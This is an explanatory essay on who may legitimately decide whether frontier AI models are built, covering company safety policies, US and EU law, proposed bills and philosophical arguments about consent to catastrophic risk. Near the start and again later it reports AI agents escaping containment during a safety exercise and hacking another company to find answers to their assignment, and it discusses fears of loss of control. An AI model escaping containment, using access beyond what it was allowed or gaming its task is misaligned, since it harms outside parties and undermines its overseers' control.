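# Democratic legitimacy and public participation in decisions to build frontier AI

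## Who decides today whether a frontier AI model is built?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. "General-purpose" distinguishes it from software with a single job, such as reading X-rays. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task. The models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Few organisations can afford to build such a model. In the United States the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

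A developer builds a frontier AI model in stages. During pretraining, which can run for months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. What it learns is stored in a very large file of numbers, called the weights. Further training then shapes how the model behaves. The developer's own staff usually start using the model before customers can, and public release comes last.

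A go/no-go decision is about whether to build or release something at all, rather than how to make it safer. For a frontier model, it can come before pretraining, before internal use or before release. A "no" just before release comes too late to prevent some of the harms people fear, because thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights and the model can misbehave inside the company's own systems.

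The most serious of these harms are catastrophic risks, meaning the chance of mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or extinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, warns of loss of control over AI systems and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. His main example is an incident earlier in 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find answers to their assignment. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

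That is a forecast from someone who sells the technology, and Axios notes that some critics regard talk of doom as industry hype. Yet the companies also put the warning in documents for investors. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Prospectuses tend to list every conceivable danger, since a company that omits one risks lawsuits, so the phrase is not an estimate of probability, but it does show that the company regards the danger as real enough to disclose.

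### The companies decide

As of December 2026, the company building a frontier AI model decides at every stage whether to proceed, under a safety policy it wrote itself. Such a policy typically names the dangerous capabilities the company will test for, the safeguards each level of capability requires, and what the company will do if those safeguards are not ready. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes three such promises: Meta would "stop development", OpenAI would "halt further development", and Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The office says none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to honour its promise.

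Two disclosures since then complicate that charge. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on who will write the AI rules in 2027. So companies do sometimes choose "no", at least for a while. But executives made both decisions, and the public learned of them from essays the executives published on 30 November, after Anthropic's delay had begun and two months after OpenAI's pause had. Internal warnings also do not always lead to a pause. Basu relays a New York Times report that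 OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Ziosi and colleagues describe risk planning, the first step in risk management, as the point at which an organisation decides which outsiders to engage and how much risk is acceptable. A frontier developer makes both decisions itself. It sets its own risk tolerance, the level of risk it will accept for a given benefit, although most of the people who would bear a catastrophic risk work elsewhere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes of Anthropic's belief that safe AI is possible that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

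### What the law requires

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to consult the public before it trains a model. Congress has passed no general statute on frontier models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on them, which Fortune (2026) describes as setting up a voluntary collaboration with the companies. The terms of that collaboration were hard for the public to see, and in September a coalition of advocates wrote to the president to object to a confidential process and ask that the government publish its framework for reviewing frontier systems (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

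State and European law goes further, mostly through disclosure and checks by officials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. Californians can read a company's policy, but the company does not have to consult them about it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Commission can require a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but it does not license training runs, and the Act gives the public no hearing on a particular model. Chinese regulators also check certain chatbots close to release, requiring a security assessment and a filing before the public can use them.

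Data centres get more public scrutiny than the AI models trained in them. Local governments in the United States commonly hold hearings before they rezone land for a data centre. Residents can object to the noise or to the demand for power and water, but the hearings do not cover what a model trained there might be able to do. Parekh recounts that candidates for governor who ran on tougher data centre rules won in November 2026 in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

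### The Accord, the Amodei plan and the Sanders–Casar bill

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of the same day announced an order to replace the older term with "super intelligence".

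*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems they uncover. The Accord set no deadlines, but the companies accepted some in early December, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold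 a board committee meeting that reviews compliance.

The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The firms therefore still decide whether to build a model. An auditor may report that a control has failed, but neither the auditor nor the government gains any power to stop a training run. None of the four layers gives the public a role.

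Amodei's plan of November 2026 would move the decision. Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start", and has since written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put everyone at risk. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises the legislation that Amodei wants:

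- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
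- A "speed limit", perhaps a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build the next one, would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
- The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei now favours having a qualified agency hold back any model that passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh says the combined effect is close to a licence to train. The agency would decide whether a model goes ahead, or could at least veto a company's decision to proceed.

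None of the five principles provides for consulting the public on a particular model. Some consultation might happen anyway, because Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking decisions, and US agencies must generally publish drafts of binding rules and take comments on them. The public could then comment on where the thresholds lie, though probably not on whether a given model should go ahead. The September essay says that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", which leaves open who has a say in whether to build it. Amodei regards a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not develop it first.

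Critics object to both the author and the ambition of Amodei's plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race he proposes to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of the proposed law but finds Anthropic's safety standard "still woefully inadequate", and so doubts that the company should be racing to set an example.

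Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to settle part of the matter. Their bill, announced on 3 September 2026, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the term more narrowly than the Accord does, as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because AI would only have to match human performance, the definition could cover systems that companies hope to build soon. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison.

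Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of AI experts, to supervise all other AI. His announcement of the bill makes a strong democratic claim: "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future." But the bill's summary mentions no public consultation, assembly or vote through which they would do so, which leaves the public's role as electing legislators. Pollsters have also asked people about the bill, but the results bind nobody.

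Congress may matter more than usual in 2027. Democrats take control of both houses in January after midterm elections in which voters showed that they were "unhappy about AI", as Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan told Stanton. Any bill still needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Time is also short. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

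### Three questions that people run together

Debates over plans to build frontier AI often mix three questions: whether it is wise to build the next model, who may decide that for everyone else, and how, if at all, the public should be heard.

Legitimacy is the right of a decision-maker to decide for others, and it does not depend on whether the decision is a good one. Suppose that a company trains a powerful model, the safeguards hold, and the model helps to cure diseases. Someone may still object that the company had no right to risk other people's lives. If a national vote approves the same model and disaster follows, the voters chose badly, but the objection about rights is much weaker, at least inside that country. Standing is a person's or body's entitlement to take a decision or to have a say in it, and people can have standing to speak without having standing to decide.

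Amodei's essays are mostly about how fast it is wise to build frontier AI and with what safeguards. Karpf's complaint is about who may decide. Sanders also talks about who may decide, but the bill he offers is a ban, which answers the question of what is wise. There is also a dispute about whether anyone has the right to impose a catastrophic risk on people who have not consented to it, and better safety engineering alone would not end that dispute. Someone who thinks that only an elected government may approve a frontier model can still favour any of the four procedures below for hearing the public, or none of them.

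### Four ways to hear the public

A public consultation is an open invitation to comment on a proposal. The deciding authority publishes the proposal with its reasons and a list of questions, and sets a closing date some weeks or months away. Anyone may reply, including companies and campaign groups. Officials read and summarise the replies, and the authority then publishes its decision, usually with a response to the main points. The replies are useful for the facts and objections they contain, but counting those for and against reveals little about public opinion, because people choose whether to reply and so do not form a representative sample.

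People who respond to a public consultation are entitled only to have their views considered. English courts judge consultations by four tests from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. The authority must consult while its plans are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for an intelligent reply, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the replies into account. A court can quash a decision that fails these tests, but it will not order the authority to agree with the replies.

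A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to mirror the population and make recommendations on a question set by a government or other sponsor. Organisers invite thousands of randomly selected households. Only a small share accept, and those who do tend to have more education and more interest in politics, so a second lottery corrects the balance by age, sex, region, education and sometimes opinion. The assembly often has between 50 and 150 members, who are usually paid for their time. Over several weekends they question experts and advocates from each side, talk in small groups with a trained facilitator, draft recommendations and vote on them.

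The members of a citizens' assembly decide what to recommend, but the sponsor sets the question and nearly always decides what happens afterwards. Ireland's assembly of 2016–2018, with 99 citizens and a judge as chair, recommended a more liberal abortion law. The recommendation had no legal force, so the members could only have objected if the government had shelved the report. Instead, a parliamentary committee took it up, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 about two thirds of voters approved the change.

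A deliberative poll is designed to measure how people's opinions change once they are informed. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988. Researchers survey a random sample, then invite the respondents to a meeting and send them balanced briefing papers that people on opposing sides have checked. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, agree on questions, and put them to a panel of experts with competing views. They then answer the original questionnaire again in private. The difference between the two rounds indicates this change, and a control group that did not attend helps rule out other causes, such as the week's news.

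Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to reach agreement or draft recommendations. Sample size also matters more than in an assembly. A true random sample of 500 gives a percentage within about 4 points of the population's figure 95% of the time, while a sample of 100 only gets within about 10. An assembly of 100 can still produce good reasons for a recommendation, but it is too small to show reliably whether 48% or 55% of an informed public would approve. Participants in a deliberative poll have no power over the decision unless an authority promises beforehand to follow the result.

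A referendum puts a question to the whole electorate. A legislature calls it or, in some countries, citizens force it by petition. In Switzerland, 100,000 signatures gathered within 18 months bring a proposed constitutional amendment to a national vote. Once the wording is settled, the two sides campaign and people vote. Voters cannot amend the question or attach conditions, and they do not have to study the matter first.

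Of the four, only a referendum can let the public make the decision itself, and only if the law makes the result binding. When the United Kingdom voted on a new electoral system in 2011, Parliament had obliged ministers to introduce the system if a majority voted yes. The Act behind the 2016 vote on leaving the European Union imposed no such duty, and the Supreme Court held that Parliament still had to legislate before ministers could begin the withdrawal. The United States has no procedure for a national referendum. About half of its states let citizens put laws to a vote, so a state ballot on frontier models is possible, though most of the people a catastrophe would harm would live outside that state.

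## Does imposing catastrophic risk require consent?

In a thought experiment by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, a taxi is carrying a passenger and two close relatives towards a canal when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap to save five minutes. Any sane passenger would say no, because there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

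Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, the day after the paper's date. Altman also expected a benefit, a useful product for many millions of customers, but Häggström thinks he had even more reason for restraint than the driver. The taxi's 1% is a known probability, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new model will take control from humans or kill them all. The model puts eight billion lives at risk, compared with four in the taxi. The driver also asked the passengers first, whereas Altman did not ask the people he was putting at risk. The point about numbers is the weakest, because the possible benefit also grows with the number of people. The point about asking would hold even if the risk were very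 small.

People can object to a risk imposed without their consent even if no catastrophe follows. If a driver makes a dangerous jump without asking his passengers and lands safely, they still have every right to be furious, although it is hard to say why. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) discusses the legal philosopher Stephen Perry, who denies that a risk is itself a harm. Suppose that a toxin in workplace air gives 25% of the workers a lung disease. Each worker either is susceptible or isn't, so the 25% describes the group and our ignorance about its members, and the risk is not an additional harm to any of them. Perry still thinks that imposing a risk can infringe people's rights, because they have an interest in being secure as well as in not getting hurt.

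Häggström also cites a real precedent. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, though they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead anyway, in secret. The physicists turned out to be right, but they did not know that beforehand, and nobody outside the project had agreed to the risk.

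### How much risk, and how often

Consent would hardly matter if the risk were small enough. Häggström would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing him, since crossing a street is far more dangerous. The limit must lie somewhere above that, and he tries one in a million. If a model has that chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

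Häggström thinks this is a lot of deaths to accept for a single product and that the figure deserves serious weight, but he doesn't base his case on it because it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a slim chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, uses similar reasoning, and decision theorists still disagree about when it is valid. Counting future generations makes the problem worse. With 10¹⁶ possible future people, a cautious published estimate, the same one-in-a-million risk comes to 10 billion expected deaths. Some larger estimates, which include people settling other galaxies, give trillions of expected deaths even at a risk of 10⁻³⁰. By that reasoning, even crossing a street would be too dangerous. Häggström now considers future people unnecessary to his argument, which works with only the people alive today.

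The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested in 2023 that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept for the sake of AI's benefits. He put his own at 2%, because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from some of them. Häggström declines to name his number but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He wants developers to show that the risk is small before they deploy anything. Many researchers would put the present risk lower than he does.

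Aaronson meant his 2% to cover AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each release, because there will be a GPT-6 and a GPT-7, as well as rival companies' models. If each release carried a 2% risk, the cumulative chance of extinction would pass one half at the 35th release (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51). To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, the risk per release would have to be about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

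The calculation assumes that the risk from each release is independent of the others. If one underlying fact decides the outcome of every release, such as whether a widely used training method produces trustworthy models, the total risk stays much closer to 2%. Surviving so far is little evidence either way, since with an independent 2% risk per release, humanity would survive ten releases about 82% of the time. Saying "I accept a 2% risk" therefore means very little as consent unless the speaker specifies what the 2% covers, such as one release or all of them.

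### If everyone has a veto

Informed consent is permission given by each affected person who understands the risk and is free to refuse. In medicine, it lets a patient without medical expertise refuse treatment that any number of doctors recommend. Plato, by contrast, used the physician's authority over the sick as an argument against democracy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. Modern medicine can give patients this veto because each operation is performed on one person, whose refusal doesn't stop anyone else from having surgery.

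People cannot each accept or refuse the risk from a frontier AI model, as they can with a medical treatment. Häggström takes the resulting problem from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Giving each of 8 billion people a veto would stop any project that affects many people, along with most of the technical progress that has made societies rich. With anything less than a veto, some people bear the risk against their will, and Hansson says we should not call that informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". He also objects that nobody can list exactly who a large project affects, and that informed consent limits the public to accepting or refusing a finished proposal, when people could help work out the alternatives. For frontier AI, these might include narrower systems, a delay, or different safeguards.

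The veto problem applies well beyond AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), requiring actual agreement to every risk would let any resident forbid anyone else to drive a car in her town, creating "a society of stalemates". Exempting risks below some probability doesn't help much. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights, and he saw no principled answer in a tradition that treats even the theft of a penny as a violation.

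A right not to be put at risk has to allow exceptions. Steigleder proposes that nobody may expose others to a risk of serious harm "without sufficient reasons", and that everyone may, within limits, do things that put others at risk. He distinguishes risks we must tolerate because a general ban would severely restrict people's freedom, such as the risks of ordinary movement, from risks that would do too much damage to the people exposed if they were generally permitted. Training a frontier model seems to belong to the second kind, because people can live freely without doing it and it could harm everyone. The developer therefore needs a sufficient reason, and several philosophers have tried to say what could count as one when the people exposed have not actually consented.

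### What people could reasonably agree to

Some answers replace actual consent with hypothetical consent. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who they would be in it, or even the probabilities. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi gave them equal odds of being anyone and concluded that they would maximise average welfare. Applied to extinction risk, Rawls's rule would seem to forbid almost any gamble with everyone's life, while Harsanyi's would allow many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that this approach is unlikely to settle the question, because real-life risks have little to do with not knowing who one is.

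T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which does not use a veil of ignorance, holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that two rules limit what counts as reasonable. Objections must come from single individuals, who cannot add theirs together, and nobody may reject a principle that burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. So it is wrong to kill Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because his objection outweighs that of any one of them and they cannot combine theirs.

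Contractualists disagree about when imposing risk is permissible, and Endörfer illustrates the disagreement with air travel. Suppose that ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and that each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being severely injured by falling debris. Ex ante contractualists consider the objections each person could raise before the planes take off. They permit flying because a one-in-a-million risk is a very light burden compared with giving up flying. Ex post contractualists consider the objections someone could raise afterwards. Debris will injure about ten people, and the chance that it injures nobody is roughly one in 22,000. Since someone will almost certainly suffer a severe injury, which is much worse than giving up flying, ex post contractualists forbid it. Critics reply that this view would also forbid much of ordinary life.

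Extinction risk differs from the risk of aeroplane debris because either everyone dies or nobody does. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people and otherwise kills nobody, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, the same as if each person faced a separate one-in-a-million risk. With separate risks, though, about 8,000 people almost certainly die, while with the model nobody dies in 999,999 cases out of a million. Endörfer allows ex post contractualists to discount a harm unless it is foreseeable, which means, roughly, that at least one person is nearly certain to suffer it. Their test, the strict one for aeroplanes, is therefore lenient for a rare disaster that would strike everyone at once. This awkward result suggests that philosophers did not design the test with extinction in mind.

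The test becomes strict again when releases are repeated, because contractualists judge general principles rather than single acts. Under a principle that lets companies release one model after another, each with an independent 2% risk of causing extinction, the cumulative probability of extinction reaches 99% at the 228th release. By then extinction is foreseeable in Endörfer's sense, so anyone could reject the principle even if no single release looked unreasonable.

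The ex ante version does not clearly favour refusing to build either. Suppose building a model exposes a healthy 25-year-old woman, who expects to live another 60 years, to a 2% risk of death. She loses 1.2 expected years. Suppose the model also has a 10% chance of leading to a cure in time to give a man dying of cancer 20 more years. Refusing to build it deprives him of 2 expected years, so his objection to refusing outweighs her objection to building. If the chance of a cure is 5%, he loses only one expected year and her objection is stronger. These numbers are invented, but applying the theory would require similar estimates, and companies and their critics disagree about the size of the risks and benefits.

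Compensation makes many risks easier to justify. In another of Endörfer's examples, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. The philosopher Rahul Kumar would permit aviation if airlines take due care and anyone they injure can claim compensation. Endörfer objects that ex ante contractualists cannot support a full claim. If they discount Jeb's complaint to a millionth of the loss of an arm because the injury was that unlikely, the complaint seems to justify only a tiny fraction of the payment. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI could make full compensation impossible. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or collect. A disaster that killed a million people would leave claimants, but at 10 million dollars a life, compensation would total 10 trillion dollars, which no developer could pay.

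Ronald Dworkin's objection to Rawls, that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, also applies to this whole approach. The fact that I could reasonably have agreed to something may show that it is fair, but it does not show that I agreed. Likewise, the taxi passengers have not consented just because reasonable people in their position would have.

### Exchanging risks and running experiments

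Hansson's own proposal relies on reciprocity. I may endanger you by driving, and in return you may do the same to me. Hansson extends this idea to risks and benefits of different kinds, so that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage, with some correction for people who are worse off because of illness or disability.

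Frontier AI currently fits Hansson's argument badly. Only a handful of companies can train such models, so almost nobody can impose a similar risk in return. Each person exposed, including a subsistence farmer who never uses a chatbot, would instead have to benefit in exchange for the risk. No law on frontier models requires developers to share the gains with the people they endanger. If a government changed that, for instance by guaranteeing access to medicines that AI helped to discover, Hansson's argument would be stronger.

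Extinction risk is fair in one respect, since the executives who take it are exposed to it along with everyone else. But sharing the risk may not make them prudent. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even greater risks.

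Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, because nobody can learn all its effects until society uses it. Taking clinical trials as his starting point, he published a list in 2016 of sixteen conditions for judging when such an experiment is acceptable. The experimenters should contain the hazards as far as they reasonably can, scale up gradually, monitor the results and be able to stop. The subjects should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should also approve it, which serves much of the purpose of a patient's signed consent in a clinical trial.

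AI companies meet some of these conditions in part. They usually try a model on their own staff first, then on a few customers, and watch what happens. But people cannot withdraw from the experiment by deleting a chatbot if the danger is an engineered pandemic. Companies also could not stop the experiment after a lasting loss of human control, which is the case that matters most. The OpenAI agents that escaped during a safety exercise in 2026 did little damage. A defender of the experimental view could fairly say that experimenters learn from small failures, but that argument only works while the failures stay small. No democratically legitimate body has approved a frontier model.

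### Is using AI a way of consenting to it?

Defenders of the companies sometimes reply that the public has already agreed by using the products. Two months after ChatGPT launched, 100 million people were using it voluntarily. This does show that people find the technology useful, which should count when weighing its benefits.

Using AI falls well short of consenting to catastrophic risk from it. Few users know what the developers themselves say about the danger, and many aren't really free to refuse, because their employers expect them to use AI or their competitors already do. A more basic problem is that refusing doesn't reduce a person's risk. Someone who never opens a chatbot faces the same risk from a runaway model as someone who uses one all day, and billions of people have never used one. Taxi passengers accept the ordinary hazards of traffic but not reckless driving, and asking a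 chatbot to plan a week's meals likewise doesn't authorise anyone to build its successor. Paying customers do help to finance the next model, which gives them some responsibility for it but no authority to accept the risk on their neighbours' behalf.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of never asking people whether they want AI chatbots. That is close to the truth. Both companies have run small public input exercises, but these were about how a model should behave rather than whether to build it.

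### The harms of refusing

Anyone who would halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, has to justify the consequences of halting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of extinction by AI, has recently argued for building it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that without it, 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. A superintelligence that shared our aims might find cures for most of what kills them, and none of those people agreed to go without such cures. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette that critics often invoke.

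His simplest calculation is a go/no-go decision between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. An average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

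(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

and that is true for any *x* below 97.1%.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit in Bostrom's calculation would be 33.3%. The result also assumes that people care as much about the year 3000 as about next year. If they discount the future at 3% a year and safety never improves, Bostrom's formulas give a limit of about 44%. He also notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once, though they would have no reason to refuse it if every extra year were equally valuable to them.

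Waiting may also make the launch safer. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, Bostrom finds that the best wait is 8.1 months without discounting and 2.6 years with the 3% discount rate. If the risk starts at 50%, the waits are 9.4 and 11.3 years. He advises developers to move quickly until they have the capability, and then perhaps pause briefly before full deployment, when they can test the actual system.

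The 8-month wait depends heavily on a simplification. Bostrom's timing formula gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which among 8 billion people would mean 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. Most people's risk is low now and rises late in life, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the formula implies. With the real death rate, the formula gives a wait of roughly ten years. This weakens the case for hurrying but does not affect the 97.1% figure. A cruder calculation also weakens the case for hurrying. Sixty-two million people are about 0.8% of humanity, so even if superintelligence would end all death on the day of its launch, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points.

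Bostrom counts only people alive now, leaving future generations for later work, and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or into the military, governments might build an oppressive apparatus to enforce the pause, or a short moratorium might become a permanent ban.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström replies that most people do not value their lives as Bostrom's calculation assumes. He expects the average person to refuse a chance of living to 1,000 if it came with a 95% or 20% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030, and probably even with a 1% risk. He offers no survey evidence for this, and someone with months to live might answer differently from a 25-year-old. His stronger objection is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he calls elitist.

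Bostrom's own comparison with surgery makes the complaint a strong one. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against her will has wronged her, even if the odds were good and she recovers. Showing that a patient would be wise to accept the operation does not show that the surgeon may go ahead, and a proof that 97% is a good bet would not show that Altman may either. But surgery differs from superintelligence in a way that helps Bostrom. Each patient in a hospital decides for herself, whereas superintelligence is one operation for everybody, so a healthy person who refuses it also refuses on behalf of the dying. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and people who are comfortable and secure have more to gain from waiting.

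People who decline to build superintelligence arguably only fail to save the dying man, while the disease kills him. This distinction counts against the idea that everyone has a duty to build, but it has less force when the state gets involved. A law like the Sanders–Casar bill would threaten people with prison for developing a technology that others are counting on, and that is an act with foreseeable effects on people who did not agree to it. So if every affected person may veto the building of superintelligence, it is hard to see why every affected person may not also veto the ban. A unanimity rule cannot settle this dispute, because the side that benefits from the default would always win.

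### Collective consent and "strong public buy-in"

Häggström thinks companies still need consent despite the veto problem, but he asks for collective consent, in which a public agrees as a whole through a procedure that binds those who disagree. His 2025 paper calls for elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and a well-informed electorate. The 2026 American midterms partly met this standard, but the winning candidates for governor who ran on AI were talking about data centres, and only Americans could vote. In his reply to Bostrom, he goes further and asks for "consent from a solid majority of the world's population", which no existing body could collect.

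Collective consent doesn't answer Hansson's objection, because people who vote no still bear the risk. It gives them an equal say and normally a chance to reverse the decision later. Losing voters accept a great deal because there will be another election. If voters approve a model that then kills everyone, nobody can reverse the decision, which is a reason to require more than a bare majority for building. A decision not to build can be reversed, though too late for people who die in the meantime.

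The best-known demand for public agreement is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the public gives its "strong public buy-in". Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

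Both conditions must hold, so the public could keep the prohibition in place but could not lift it alone. Even the signatories give the buy-in condition uneven attention. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Bengio as wanting the public to have a much stronger say. In the same release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures and does not mention the public. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, says that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK" and that his organisation did, referring to its poll of Americans.

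Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, called the statement counterproductive. Mowshowitz recounts the exchange that followed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball argued that nobody could enforce the prohibition without a global authority, which would itself be dangerous. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. That is true, but it concerns enforcement and leaves open whether companies may build superintelligence without public agreement.

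One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. Probably few have. But the inventors of the mobile phone did not warn that it might kill everyone, and governments negotiated treaties on nuclear and biological weapons rather than leave the matter to whoever could build them.

The phrase "buy-in" is a bigger weakness, because buy-in is a state of opinion that a company can try to produce, whereas consent is an answer that people can withhold when asked. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and signed the statement, remembers hearing colleagues there say that they needed to sell the public on artificial general intelligence, or people would be angry and not let them build it. A successful advertising campaign might satisfy the condition as written. A 2026 declaration, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless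 AI*, repeats "strong public buy-in" but loosens the scientific condition from a consensus that superintelligence "will" be safe to a consensus that it "can" be. Neither text specifies which public must buy in, how strongly, or who would declare that it had.

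## Who has the right to decide for everyone?

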